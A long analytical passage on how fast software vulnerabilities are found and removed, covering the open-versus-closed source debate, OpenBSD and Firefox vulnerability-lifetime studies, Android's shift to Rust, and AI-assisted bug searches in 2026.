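Many readers took Anderson's 2002 result as a claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. When he restated it in 2005, he added "in an ideal world" to the title and compared it to a theorem that, under ideal conditions, a seller can expect the same revenue from any well-designed type of auction. In practice, some European governments raised far more than others when they sold radio frequencies to phone companies, because of small differences in the auction rules. Designers can use the theorem to see which conditions to check, and Anderson wanted people to use his result in the same way.

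Much of the dispute is about whether λ is the same for both sides. If hiding the source makes faults A times harder for attackers to find and D times harder for defenders, the failure rate becomes

(D/A) × (k/t)

Anderson argued that outsiders soon do most of the testing of a closed program. He was answering the objection that a vendor's own testers can read the source, so D might be close to 1 and closed code safer. Suppose 50 employees test a product with the source for a year, and λ is as high as 100. Their work equals 5,000 years of testing without the source, but 20,000 customers trying an early version would match that in three months.

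Laurie doubts that A is much above 1. In his experience, people usually find vulnerabilities by giving a program strange input and investigating what goes wrong, and seldom by reading its source code. Someone found a serious one in the Apache web server by sending it the letter A thousands of times. Keeping source code secret also doesn't hide what a security update fixes. Laurie describes a tool that compares a program's machine code before and after an update, and its maker claimed that he could write an attack on the unpatched version within one to eight hours. Schneier, in *Open-Source Software Feels Insecure*, calls it an error to assume that secret source code makes vulnerabilities harder to find.

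This does not refute the equivalence, because outside testers can also try strange inputs and analyse machine code. If A and D are both close to 1, open and closed code are equally safe because secrecy has little effect on either attackers or defenders. Open code has an advantage only if secrecy hinders defenders more than attackers, which is most likely when they are repairing faults.

Hoepman and Jacobs mainly argue that open code can be repaired sooner. They accept that opening the source of an existing system exposes it to more attacks at first. But anyone can then repair the program and share the patch, whereas users of a closed program depend on its producer, which may take months or may no longer support the product. Their evidence that patches for open code appeared almost twice as fast comes from a single 2001 article. Laurie also regards the freedom to repair as one of the few real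 differences between open and closed code. Users who can't program can hire someone who can, just as drivers choose a mechanic.

Anderson's own list of exceptions includes several reasons for slow repair. He had seen vendors keep quiet about faults until television publicity forced them to act. His team gave one vendor nine months' notice before publication, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame. In a London talk described in The Register's *Open and closed security are roughly equivalent*, he suggested that the US National Security Agency might prefer to keep a flaw in Windows secret, because using it against foreign networks would do more for the agency's budget than helping American businesses to fix it. Customers also delay installing patches because they fear the patches may be faulty. After Laurie released his OpenSSL fixes, so many people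 failed to install them that a worm, a self-spreading program, was soon exploiting the faults. On a machine that nobody patches, *t* stops growing, whether the code is open or closed.

### Whether attackers and testers look for the same faults

Laurie also objects to applying reliability theory to security at all. Software is reliable if it works when people use it as expected, but secure only if it works under all circumstances. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, try bizarre inputs to see what breaks. Anderson replies that the mathematics applies to any class of faults, as long as there are enough of them and the definition stays the same. That answers part of the objection, since one can count vulnerabilities separately. But *t* must then measure the time people spend looking for vulnerabilities, and a million hours of ordinary word processing may add very little to it.

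Anderson agreed that hostile testers are much more effective, and that their number can change suddenly. In the early 1990s, for example, the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption.

Testers' habits have a similar effect. Brady and colleagues showed that testing removes the smallest number of faults consistent with passing the tests, which they called a version of Murphy's law. All the faults outside the area that one tester covers remain, so a program that seems reliable to that tester often fails quickly when a second one tries it. They concluded that several testers should work in parallel. An attacker can exploit the same gaps by concentrating on a part of the system that volunteers find dull, such as the software that controls smartcard readers, while defenders have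 to cover the whole system.

Faults can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash card PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, they soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Before those attacks, *t* had hardly increased because so few people were looking for faults.

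The k/t law also describes only the long run. When someone publishes a new kind of attack, it may be easy to check the source of Linux for the weakness and much harder to test Windows for it, which gives people attacking Linux a head start. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* argues that hidden code helps against a first attack, or against attackers who do not learn from earlier ones. Attackers can try the same software repeatedly and tell each other what they find, so this benefit should fade.

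### Comparing Windows and Linux

Open code might also start with fewer or less troublesome faults, which would mean a lower k. Anderson suggested that programmers take more care when they know others will read their work, and that commercial deadlines make even good programmers careless.

Anderson looked for a sign of this in the roughly 50 vulnerabilities a year reported in both Windows and Linux. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so its *t* should have been larger and its failure rate 10 to 20 times lower. He thought the failure rate was clearly not that much lower, and inferred that Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing.

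The report counts do not support that inference. Under the k/t law, a product with 20 times as many users has a twentieth of the failure rate per hour of use, but 20 times as many hours of use each year. These effects cancel, so the number of faults found per year depends only on k and on how long the product has been in use. Two products of the same age and quality would both have about 50 reports a year even if one was 20 times as reliable per hour.

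Anderson proposed a better comparison, between the open and closed versions of a program that had split in two. Both versions would start with the same faults, so the original code could not explain a later difference in reliability. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of access to the source from the effects of differences in new code, users and repair speed.

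## OpenBSD: twenty-two years of security faults

Reliability growth models predict that if programmers keep repairing a program and add nothing to it, reports of new faults become rarer. A yearly count of reports cannot test this because it mixes old faults with ones that programmers have just added, so researchers have to follow a fixed set of faults for years. For vulnerabilities, some of the best records come from OpenBSD, a free operating system that split off from an older one, NetBSD, in 1996. Its developers have long put security first, and anyone can inspect every change they have made to the code.

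### Rescorla's doubts about searching for vulnerabilities

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for evidence that searching for vulnerabilities makes software safer. He used a US government index to count the vulnerabilities reported each quarter in one release of each of four operating systems. The totals were 111 for Windows NT 4.0, 106 for Solaris 2.5.1, 51 for Red Hat Linux 7.0 and 39 for FreeBSD 4.0. If a release's vulnerabilities were running out, its quarterly counts should have fallen as it aged.

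Neither a straight line nor an exponential curve showed a statistically clear fall for any of the four. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, and found a clear fall for only one year out of four. When he pooled all 1,391 vulnerabilities in his data, he got a falling curve with a half-life of about 34 months. But he thought pooling exaggerated the fall, because many of the programs were too new to contain old vulnerabilities.

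He drew a conclusion about whether people should publish the vulnerabilities they find. Publication tells attackers about the vulnerability, and many users are slow to install the patch. Let C be the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and C′ the extra cost if attackers find the vulnerability first and exploit it in secret for a while. A finder who publishes causes the cost C for certain. A finder who keeps quiet causes C + C′, but only if an attacker rediscovers the vulnerability, which has probability p. Publishing therefore reduces the expected cost only if

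p(C + C′) > C

If vulnerabilities are not running out, there must be so many that p is close to zero, and publishing does more harm than good. Rescorla also considered the case where the pooled curve is right and attackers eventually rediscover everything. Not publishing would then only postpone the harm. But if people discount future harm by 3 per cent a year, publishing is still worthwhile only when secret exploitation adds more than 12 per cent to the harm. He doubted that it added so much. He suggested moving some effort from searching to faster patching and recovery, but did not claim to have shown that searching was useless.

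Much depends on p, and Rescorla acknowledged on a mailing list that year that rediscovery needed more study. In *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, Ozment (2007) looked for rediscoveries in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 vulnerabilities credited to outside finders, at least 14 (7.7 per cent) had two or more independent finders. These finders all reported the vulnerability before Microsoft patched it, which usually took less than three months. Rescorla's pooled curve gives a 6 per cent chance of rediscovery in three months, so the bulletins fit a slowly shrinking pool of vulnerabilities better than a practically endless one. The bulletins are not conclusive because, as Rescorla had suggested, people may keep rediscovering the easy vulnerabilities while many difficult ones remain.

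### The vulnerabilities already in release 2.3

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), set out to test Rescorla's finding with better data. By their account, he found no clear fall in reports of security faults in three of four systems, and a fall in the fourth, Red Hat Linux 6.2, that other factors might explain. They chose OpenBSD partly because its developers paid attention to security. If reports did not fall there, they were unlikely to fall in systems whose developers cared less about security.

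Ozment and Schechter studied the fifteen OpenBSD releases from 2.3, in May 1998, to 3.7, and collected vulnerability reports until November 2005. They merged OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases, which gave them 140 vulnerabilities. For each one, they read through older versions of the code by hand to find the first release that contained it. They counted closely related vulnerabilities as one if they were reported within a few days of each other.

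Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already in release 2.3. In the balance equation, *a* is zero for this group, since nobody can add a vulnerability to a release that is already out. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a count that omits one of the 87. The median time to find them was 961 days, or 2.6 years. The true median must be at least that long, because the calculation leaves out any that nobody had found by 2005.

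Reports of vulnerabilities in newer code showed the opposite trend. The table below adds up Ozment and Schechter's counts for each release before and after a point near the middle of the study.

| Release current when the vulnerability came to light | Already in 2.3 | Added later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| 3.0 to 3.7 | 32 | 35 | 67 |

Someone who always ran the latest release would have seen almost as many vulnerability reports in the later years as in the earlier ones, because programmers were adding new vulnerabilities while the old ones became rarer.

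The new code showed no sign of being safer. Within four years of release, people found 5.8 vulnerabilities per million lines in release 2.3, and 6.2 per million in the lines that releases 2.4 to 3.0 added or changed. The second figure is probably too low, because the method counted many old lines as new after programmers renamed files. On the other hand, some of the new code handled encryption, which attracts more attention from people looking for vulnerabilities. In any case, at least 61 per cent of the lines in release 3.7 had not changed since release 2.3.

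### The Laplace test

A fall from 58 to 28 could in principle be luck. Ozment and Schechter checked this with the Laplace test, which Rescorla had also used. If reports arrive at random but at a constant rate, their dates should be spread evenly over the study, so the average date should be close to the midpoint. If the rate is falling, more reports come early and the average date moves forward. For n reports over T days, the test measures the difference in standard errors:

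U = (average date − T/2) ÷ (T/√(12n))

If the rate were constant, U would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. If the 58 OpenBSD reports in the first half of the 2,738-day study and the 28 in the second were spread evenly within each half, the average report would come on day 1,130 instead of day 1,369, the midpoint. One standard error is about 85 days, so U is roughly −2.8. Ozment and Schechter used the actual dates and found that the fall became statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

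This may explain part of the disagreement with Rescorla, who had only about three years of reports for FreeBSD and Red Hat. It does not explain his results for Windows NT and Solaris, for which he had about seven years of reports, and more of them than Ozment and Schechter had for release 2.3. Perhaps OpenBSD's developers were removing vulnerabilities faster than others. More people may also have been searching Windows NT and Solaris for vulnerabilities as their use spread, which would have continued to produce new reports.

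### Musa's logarithmic model

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven reliability growth models to the gaps between reports. Only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and prediction. In Jelinski and Moranda's model, each repair lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount, whereas in Musa's each one lowers it by a fixed percentage. After m finds, the discovery rate is

λ₀e^(−θm)

where λ₀ is the rate at the start and θ sets the size of each step. The expected wait for the next find is 1 divided by this rate. Adding up the waits gives e^(θm) = 1 + λ₀θt, approximately, so the rate after t days is

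λ(t) = λ₀/(1 + λ₀θt)

When t is large, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the rate approaches 1/(θt), which is the k/t law with k = 1/θ.

For the old OpenBSD vulnerabilities, the fitted rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 a day over 87 finds. That makes θ about 0.0087 and k about 115, and the formula becomes

λ(t) = 115/(t + 2,260)

It is as if testing had begun about six years before release 2.3. That is plausible, because much of the code came from NetBSD, and OpenBSD's developers had already done a large security audit. The earlier start also means the rate was still some way from a pure 1/t curve when the study ended.

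Musa's model has no finite total of vulnerabilities, because the expected number of finds grows as a logarithm, which slows down without ever reaching a limit. Ozment and Schechter nevertheless used it to report that people had found 67.6 per cent of the old vulnerabilities, which would mean a total of about 129, with 42 still to find. The fitted curve predicts 42 more finds in less than six years and 65 in ten, so people would have found more than 129 by about 2011. At most, the 67.6 per cent could be a share of the vulnerabilities that people would find by some such date. It also doesn't measure the drop in the discovery rate, which was 53 per cent. The fitted rate at the end of the study, about one find every 42 days, is much easier to interpret.

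Ozment later extended the records, and Musa's model no longer fitted them. Two other models did. One predicted that 68 more faults would be found over the next ten years, and the other predicted 52. He came to regard his earlier use of such models as "theoretically unsound", because they assume that each discovery is independent of the others, and his tests showed that some discoveries in OpenBSD were not. The Laplace test makes a similar assumption, so its result is less certain than it looks. Ozment still concluded that the discovery rate in OpenBSD was falling.

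### From 2005 to 2020, with Firefox for comparison

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD records to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They had too many vulnerabilities to date by hand, so they used a program to find when the lines changed by each patch had last been edited. If the lines had different ages, they used the most recent date for their main results, which makes lifetimes look short. They also repeated the calculation with the earliest date.

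| | OpenBSD, 1998–2020 | Firefox, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 263 | 1,630 |
| Half repaired within | 477 days | 308 days |
| Three quarters repaired within | 1,156 days | 737 days |
| Nine tenths repaired within | 2,655 days | 1,547 days |
| Average number awaiting repair, per million lines | 3.9 | 45.9 |

Ozment and Schechter's figure of 961 days covered only the vulnerabilities already in release 2.3, and they used the earliest date when in doubt. The median of 477 days therefore does not show that people were finding OpenBSD's vulnerabilities twice as fast as before.

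For each release, Shi and colleagues calculated the number of vulnerabilities per million lines in the whole system, in the code new to that release, and in the code inherited from the previous release. The figure for the whole system fell in nearly every OpenBSD release, and Firefox followed a similar pattern. The figure for inherited code also fell, as expected when most of the code is inherited. The figure for new code fluctuated without a clear trend. Shi and colleagues concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

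The fall in the whole-system figure is partly an illusion, because a vulnerability is counted only after someone finds it. Suppose that every release contains 500 vulnerabilities and people find a fifth of the remaining ones each year. A study would then count about 446 in a release from ten years before the study ended, 180 in one from two years before, and 53 in one from six months before. The program would seem to improve steadily although nothing had changed. Shi and colleagues warn that their figures for the last few releases may be too low for this reason. The distortion could reach back further, because a tenth of OpenBSD's known vulnerabilities survived for more than seven years.

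The number of reports per year avoids this problem. Of the 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 114 were reported after the earlier study ended, or about 8 a year from 2005 to 2020, compared with about 20 a year before. Musa's curve would have predicted about 86 vulnerabilities in the old code alone in that period, three quarters of all those reported. But the old code's share was only 62 per cent in the earlier study, and developers kept adding new code, so the curve probably predicted too many.

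### The missing measure of effort

Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that reports can also become rarer because fewer people are looking. They wrote that showing vulnerabilities had become harder to find would have required adjusting for the searchers' time and skill, which vulnerability reports don't record. If the searchers had halved their effort, reports of old vulnerabilities could have dropped from 58 to 28 with hardly any change in the number remaining.

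If people had lost interest in OpenBSD as a whole, reports of vulnerabilities in newer code should have dropped as well, but in the study's own counts they nearly doubled, from 18 to 35. This is only partial evidence against a loss of interest, because there was also much more new code by then, and searchers may have moved on to it from the old code.

They also thought their figures might understate the improvement in security. OpenBSD's developers had added protections that make many vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't reflect those protections.

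Ozment proposed a market as a solution, building on an idea of Schechter's. A buyer would offer a reward for a new vulnerability in a particular system and keep raising it until somebody claimed it. If few people were searching, the reward would rise and attract more searchers. The final price would indicate how much work it takes to find a vulnerability, however many people were searching.

The comparison with Firefox is particularly weak because the study didn't measure how much effort went into finding vulnerabilities in each program. During their first nine years in the study, Firefox had almost ten times as many known vulnerabilities per million lines as OpenBSD, but they lasted an average of only 549 days, compared with 1,227 in OpenBSD. A program with many more people searching it would show both differences even if it started with no more vulnerabilities. Firefox has far more users,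 and its developer, Mozilla, pays people who report vulnerabilities. Shi and colleagues list Firefox's popularity as a possible source of bias. Their counting rules also widen the gap in known vulnerabilities, because they counted several vulnerabilities repaired by one OpenBSD patch as one but counted Firefox's separately wherever they could.

### AI searches in 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a much more intensive search. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic ran the company's new language model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times, asking it to find vulnerabilities. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers connections over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

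The flaw was in a feature that lets a receiving computer tell the sender which later pieces of data have arrived when an earlier piece is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was valid but did not check the start, an omission that was normally harmless. It also compared positions by subtracting them, which could give a result with the wrong sign when the positions were about two billion apart. An attacker could therefore send a starting position that appeared to lie both before the only gap in the list and after all the data received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the gap, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

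OpenBSD's developers added this feature in 1998, the year of release 2.3. Carlini and colleagues do not say which release first included it, so the flaw may not be one of Ozment and Schechter's old vulnerabilities. Later that month, a blogger reported in ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026) that another AI system, Codex, had helped find a 29-year-old bug in OpenBSD's file-transfer server. If the age is right, release 2.3 contained that bug, but this is one person's claim, and a bug is not always a vulnerability.

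A vulnerability surviving for 27 years fits the earlier estimates well. Extending Musa's curve to April 2026 still gives three or four discoveries a year in the code of release 2.3. Even an exponential curve through the same two rates would leave about 11 vulnerabilities undiscovered.

The number of findings is harder to reconcile with the earlier estimates. Carlini and colleagues report "several dozen more findings" from the same thousand runs. At the 2005–2020 rate of 8 reports a year, three dozen vulnerabilities would be more than four years' worth. If most of them were as old as release 2.3, a total of 129 would also look far too low. But Carlini and colleagues don't give the ages of the other findings or say how many OpenBSD's developers accepted as vulnerabilities. They were also describing their own company's product.

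A burst of discoveries like this would not contradict the earlier decline, because in the balance equation it would come from a higher *r*, not a larger *N*. Musa's curve describes what people found with the methods and effort of 1998 to 2005, and Ozment had warned that a new tool could quickly make such estimates obsolete.

Unlike the earlier studies, this search has a known cost. The thousand runs cost less than $20,000, or at most about $560 for each of the three dozen findings, not counting the researchers' time. This is close to the measure that Ozment wanted from his market. If someone repeated the search on a later release with the same model and budget, a drop in findings could not be due to searchers losing interest.

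## Android: changing the language of new code

OpenBSD's old vulnerabilities became rarer, but its programmers kept adding new ones. Google has tried to prevent new memory-safety faults, a common kind of vulnerability, in Android, its operating system for phones. These faults are mistakes in managing a program's memory, which languages such as C and C++ leave to programmers. Examples include writing past the end of a block of memory and using a block that the program has already released. An attacker who can trigger such a fault may be able to overwrite other data and take control of the program.

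Java and Kotlin prevent these faults but do not give the close control over hardware that the lower layers of an operating system need. Rust offers both, by checking memory use partly before a program runs and partly while it runs. When Google adopted Rust for Android, it ruled out rewriting its tens of millions of lines of C and C++ (*Rust in the Android platform*, 2021). It also thought a rewrite was unnecessary, because about half of Android's known memory-safety bugs were less than a year old. If people keep fixing the faults in old code and new code adds none of this kind, the total falls without a rewrite. In the balance equation, the change of language lowers *a*.

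Google did not want to rely solely on searching for bugs, because its best tools detect a memory-safety fault only when a test happens to trigger it. Some projects were also finding bugs faster than they could fix them, and some of the fixes were wrong.

### The half-life of a vulnerability

Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) turned the argument into a formula. If a vulnerability is equally likely to come to light on any day, however old it is, the share that survives for t years is

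e^(−t/L)

where L is the average lifetime. Google calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Setting e^(5/L) equal to 3.4 gives an average lifetime of 4.1 years and a half-life, which is L × ln 2, of 2.8 years. For 7.4, the average lifetime is 2.5 years and the half-life 1.7 years. The longer lifetime comes from a study of open-source projects, and the shorter one from Android and Chromium, the code on which Google builds its Chrome browser.

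A half-life of 1.7 years means that people remove a third of the vulnerabilities each year. Suppose a program contains 300 memory-safety vulnerabilities and its programmers add 100 a year, which keeps the number steady. The table shows how many vulnerabilities the program has at the end of each year if the programmers change nothing, if they move another fifth of their new code to a safe language every year, or if they move all their new code at once.

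| Year | No change | Gradual switch | Immediate switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 300 | 280 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 247 | 133 |
| 3 | 300 | 204 | 89 |
| 4 | 300 | 156 | 59 |
| 5 | 300 | 104 | 40 |

The gradual switch removes 65 per cent of the vulnerabilities in five years, or 49 per cent with a half-life of 2.8 years. In Google's own simulation, the program also doubles in size every six years. If the amount of new code in the table grows at that rate, 12 per cent a year, the program ends up with 446 vulnerabilities without the switch and 126 with the gradual switch.

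The same formula explains why Google put new code first. Writing a new line in Rust prevents, on average, 3.4 to 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities as rewriting a line of five-year-old C++ removes.

### Android's record since 2019

Android's security bulletins list the vulnerabilities that each update fixes. The 2022 figures below come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). The last column is calculated from the other two.

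| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all vulnerabilities | Other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 151 |
| 2024 | 36 | 24% | about 114 |

The 36 is a projection from the 27 that Google had counted by September 2024. The number rose slightly in 2023 because reports of all kinds were unusually numerous, but the share still fell. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

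Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell faster than the model predicts. If Android's programmers had added none after 2019, and people had searched equally hard throughout, the two half-lives would give 30 or 66 reports in 2024. The projected number was 36, close to the lower figure, even though the programmers were still writing C++. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was in memory-safe languages. Unless vulnerabilities disappear from Android faster than either half-life implies, something besides the change of language must have helped.

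Google suggested that its work on the remaining C and C++ code was part of the reason. It had added more automated testing and a memory allocator (the component that assigns blocks of memory) designed to make faults harder to exploit. The company acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation, but argued that these tools could not explain most of the change because other projects had adopted them without seeing a similar shift.

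A general loss of interest in Android is a less likely explanation for the fall in reported memory-safety vulnerabilities, because reports of other kinds roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. Researchers may still have shifted their attention to those other kinds, perhaps because the remaining memory-safety vulnerabilities had become harder to find.

The number of fixes in a single Android bulletin is a poor guide to the trend. GoogleWatchBlog's *Android* (2025) reported that Google had begun to limit monthly updates to the most urgent fixes, with larger batches still appearing occasionally. The Hacker News' *Google Confirms CVE-2026-21385 in Qualcomm Android Component Exploited* (2026) reported that Google fixed one vulnerability in January 2026, none in February and 129 in March. The October bulletin had 25 (Arghire, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*, 2026), and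 the November bulletin had 216. Such a jump could come from the release schedule, from more searching for vulnerabilities or from more faults in the code.

### Testing the exponential curve

The longer of the two lifetimes comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022). *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* covers 5,914 vulnerabilities from eleven open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, but not Android. For 1,171 vulnerabilities, earlier records identified the change that had introduced the fault. For the rest, the researchers estimated when the fault was introduced from the age of the code around each repair. An estimate for a single vulnerability could be years out, but on the known cases the method overestimated the average lifetime by only 117 days.

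Taken together, the lifetimes fit an exponential curve well. Their average was 1,501 days, and an exponential curve with that average has a median of 1,041 days, close to the measured median of 1,078. The curve doesn't fit only for lifetimes above about 5,000 days, which make up 2 per cent of the data. Few vulnerabilities can be that old, because most of the code is younger.

Within single projects the fit is weaker. The median of an exponential distribution is always 69 per cent of its average, but in the eleven projects the median ranged from 77 per cent of the average for Chromium to 102 per cent for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe most of the projects as close to 69 per cent, which is generous. Medians this high suggest that fewer vulnerabilities than expected were found soon after programmers introduced them, although the method of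 estimating dates may also have raised the medians.

More seriously, these lifetimes come only from vulnerabilities that somebody found. An exponential decline assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and Adams's IBM data contradicted that assumption for ordinary failures. If old C++ code also contains many faults that current methods almost never reveal, they are missing from the data, and the code will not become safe as quickly as the half-life implies.

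The average lifetime was also growing, by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that programmers were adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them than that they were adding fewer. Adding fewer could also have raised the average, because more of the repairs would have concerned old vulnerabilities, but it should have changed the shape of the curve, which stayed exponential. They did find one sign of improvement, which was that vulnerable code was younger than code in general. In Chromium the gap was widening, as it would if the oldest parts were running out of vulnerabilities.

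The distribution of ages among Android's memory-safety faults should now be changing, as it did not in these projects. If Android's programmers are adding few new faults, the ones people find should be older each year. Repeating Google's 2021 count of the faults' ages would test this directly.

### Whether people search old code

In 2021, half of Android's known memory-safety bugs were less than a year old, whereas only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the open-source study had lifetimes of 376 days or less. Android's rapid growth may explain part of the difference. People looking for faults in Android may also concentrate on new code, which would make old code seem safer than it is.

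Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this objection to their own results. They accepted that new code may get extra attention but did not believe that people search old code and even older code very differently. They did not measure this judgement, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. Four of the five longest-lived vulnerabilities in their set of known cases were memory faults in Linux that had survived for about 13 years. A fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs, found two of them in the code for USB devices. It had already found a batch of faults there in 2017 and found another in 2019, and a different fuzzer later found more, so even repeated searches of one small part of the system had missed some faults.

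The worst flaw in Android's November 2026 bulletin may be another example. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) describes a memory-safety fault in C++ code for preview images that could let an attacker run code on a phone without any action by its user. The file dates from 2017, but it is unclear when the fault was introduced. Even a nine-year-old fault would be consistent with the model, which predicts that between 3 and 11 per cent of vulnerabilities last that long.

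The objection affects only the half of Google's argument that concerns old code. A safe language prevents faults in new code regardless of where people search for them, but old faults disappear only if somebody keeps looking. Google has also replaced some old code that handles data from outside. BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) reports that Google added a Rust component to the modem software of its Pixel 10 phones, which otherwise contains tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++. The component reads replies from the internet's domain name system (DNS).

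### Comparing Rust with C and C++

By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. It was in a library for reading images, and programmers fixed it before any public release. Vander Stoep compares this rate of 0.2 vulnerabilities per million lines with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for C and C++, and claims a more than thousandfold reduction.

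The Rust figure rests on only one case, so the true rate could plausibly be five times higher. The code is also young, so people have had less time to search it for vulnerabilities. Given the average lifetimes above, they would have found 39 to 55 per cent of those in two-year-old code, and correcting for this would raise the rate two- or threefold. Even with both corrections, a gap of several hundredfold would remain.

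The figure for C and C++ is harder to accept as an average. At 1,000 per million lines, even 20 million lines would have contained 20,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or about 90 years' worth of reports at the 2019 rate. In 2022, Google gave this density for "many" components, such as media and Bluetooth, which handle data from outside. The figure may therefore describe the most exposed code, or include bugs that programmers fixed before release. Even if the average were a hundred times lower, Rust would still have 50 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than C and C++.

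Rust does not rule out these faults completely. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can perform operations that the language normally forbids. The image library's fault was in such a block, but Android's hardened memory allocator would have turned an attempt to exploit it into a crash.

Google also compares rollbacks, in which programmers urgently withdraw a change because of an unexpected bug. In 2024, it reported that Rust changes were rolled back less than half as often as C++ changes. In 2025, it reported that the rate for medium and large Rust changes was about a quarter of the C++ rate. That comparison covered changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. But the work was not assigned at random, and changing old, complicated C++ code may be riskier than adding to a new Rust component.

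All these figures come from Google, which is promoting its own approach. Outsiders can count the vulnerabilities in the bulletins, but they cannot see the reports that Google rejected. In *justafewbugs*, Li-Yates (2026), a security researcher in dispute with Google over rewards, claims that the company closed eight of his reports as duplicates or non-vulnerabilities but later fixed the faults. Nobody has independently confirmed this. Such cases would make the totals too low, but they would create a false decline only if Google had become more likely to reject reports of memory-safety faults in particular.

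### The faults that remain

A programmer using a safe language can still forget to check whether an app has permission to read a file. Up to 2022, the bulletins still listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month, nearly as many as before, because other kinds had replaced the memory-safety faults. The figures for 2024 imply about 12 or 13 a month.

Google replied that the remaining vulnerabilities are less dangerous. In 2022, memory-safety faults made up 36 per cent of vulnerabilities but 86 per cent of those Google rated critical, so they were about 11 times as likely as others to get that rating. They also made up 89 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit remotely. The rollback figures are relevant too, since they include bugs of every kind.

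Much of the software on a phone comes from other companies. In the March 2026 bulletin, five makers of chips and graphics processors accounted for 49 of the 129 vulnerabilities, according to the counts in Help Net Security's *Android's March 2026 security patch fixes over 100 flaws* (2026). These companies do not have to follow Google's choice of language, and Google's yearly share covers only its own code and open-source code in the Android platform.

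Many phones also never receive the repairs. Cybernews reports that 43.6 per cent of active Android devices run versions that Google no longer supports.

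## The AI bug searches of 2026: is the supply of faults running out?

Google made Android safer by adding fewer faults to it. In 2026, developers of other programs used AI models to search for existing faults much faster than people could, and some began to think they could find them all. In the balance equation, they were trying to raise *r* until hardly any faults were left.

### Mozilla's claim that defects are finite

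Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) ends by claiming that "the defects are finite" and that developers will be able to find them all. (A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the developers have a fix.) Mozilla had searched the code of its Firefox browser with two Anthropic models. The first search, with Claude Opus 4.6, led to fixes for 22 security faults in Firefox 148. The second, with an early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150, which came out in April 2026. At the rate Shi and colleagues measured for 2011 to 2020, finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox would have taken roughly a year and a half.

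Until then, Mozilla had relied on fuzzers, which reach some parts of the code better than others, and on experts who read the source. This favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for a single vulnerability while Mozilla had to protect the whole browser. Mozilla says that Mythos Preview can find every kind of vulnerability that people can, which lets defenders search with little effort too. It also says that the model found nothing that an outstanding human researcher could not have found. It therefore concludes that stronger models are unlikely to uncover a new class of faults that people can't understand, since programmers build Firefox in modules that people can understand. In a footnote, Mozilla warns that this could change if AI systems write code that people can't follow.

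The two counts do not show that the supply of faults is running out. The second search found twelve times as many faults as the first, so the first search missed well over 200 unless programmers added most of them in between. A stronger model might find as many more. To measure a decline, Mozilla would need to repeat a search with the same model and effort on a later release.

Having a finite number of faults is also less reassuring than it sounds. The IBM products that Adams studied had finitely many faults too, but most of those almost never caused a failure. Mozilla makes the stronger claim that none of the remaining faults are too hard to find. Its evidence is that experts could have found the 271 faults, but experts had searched Firefox for years without finding them.

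### The record of curl in 2026

More detailed evidence comes from curl, a much smaller program that transfers data over the internet. It has about 176,000 lines of C and an estimated thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on its faults.

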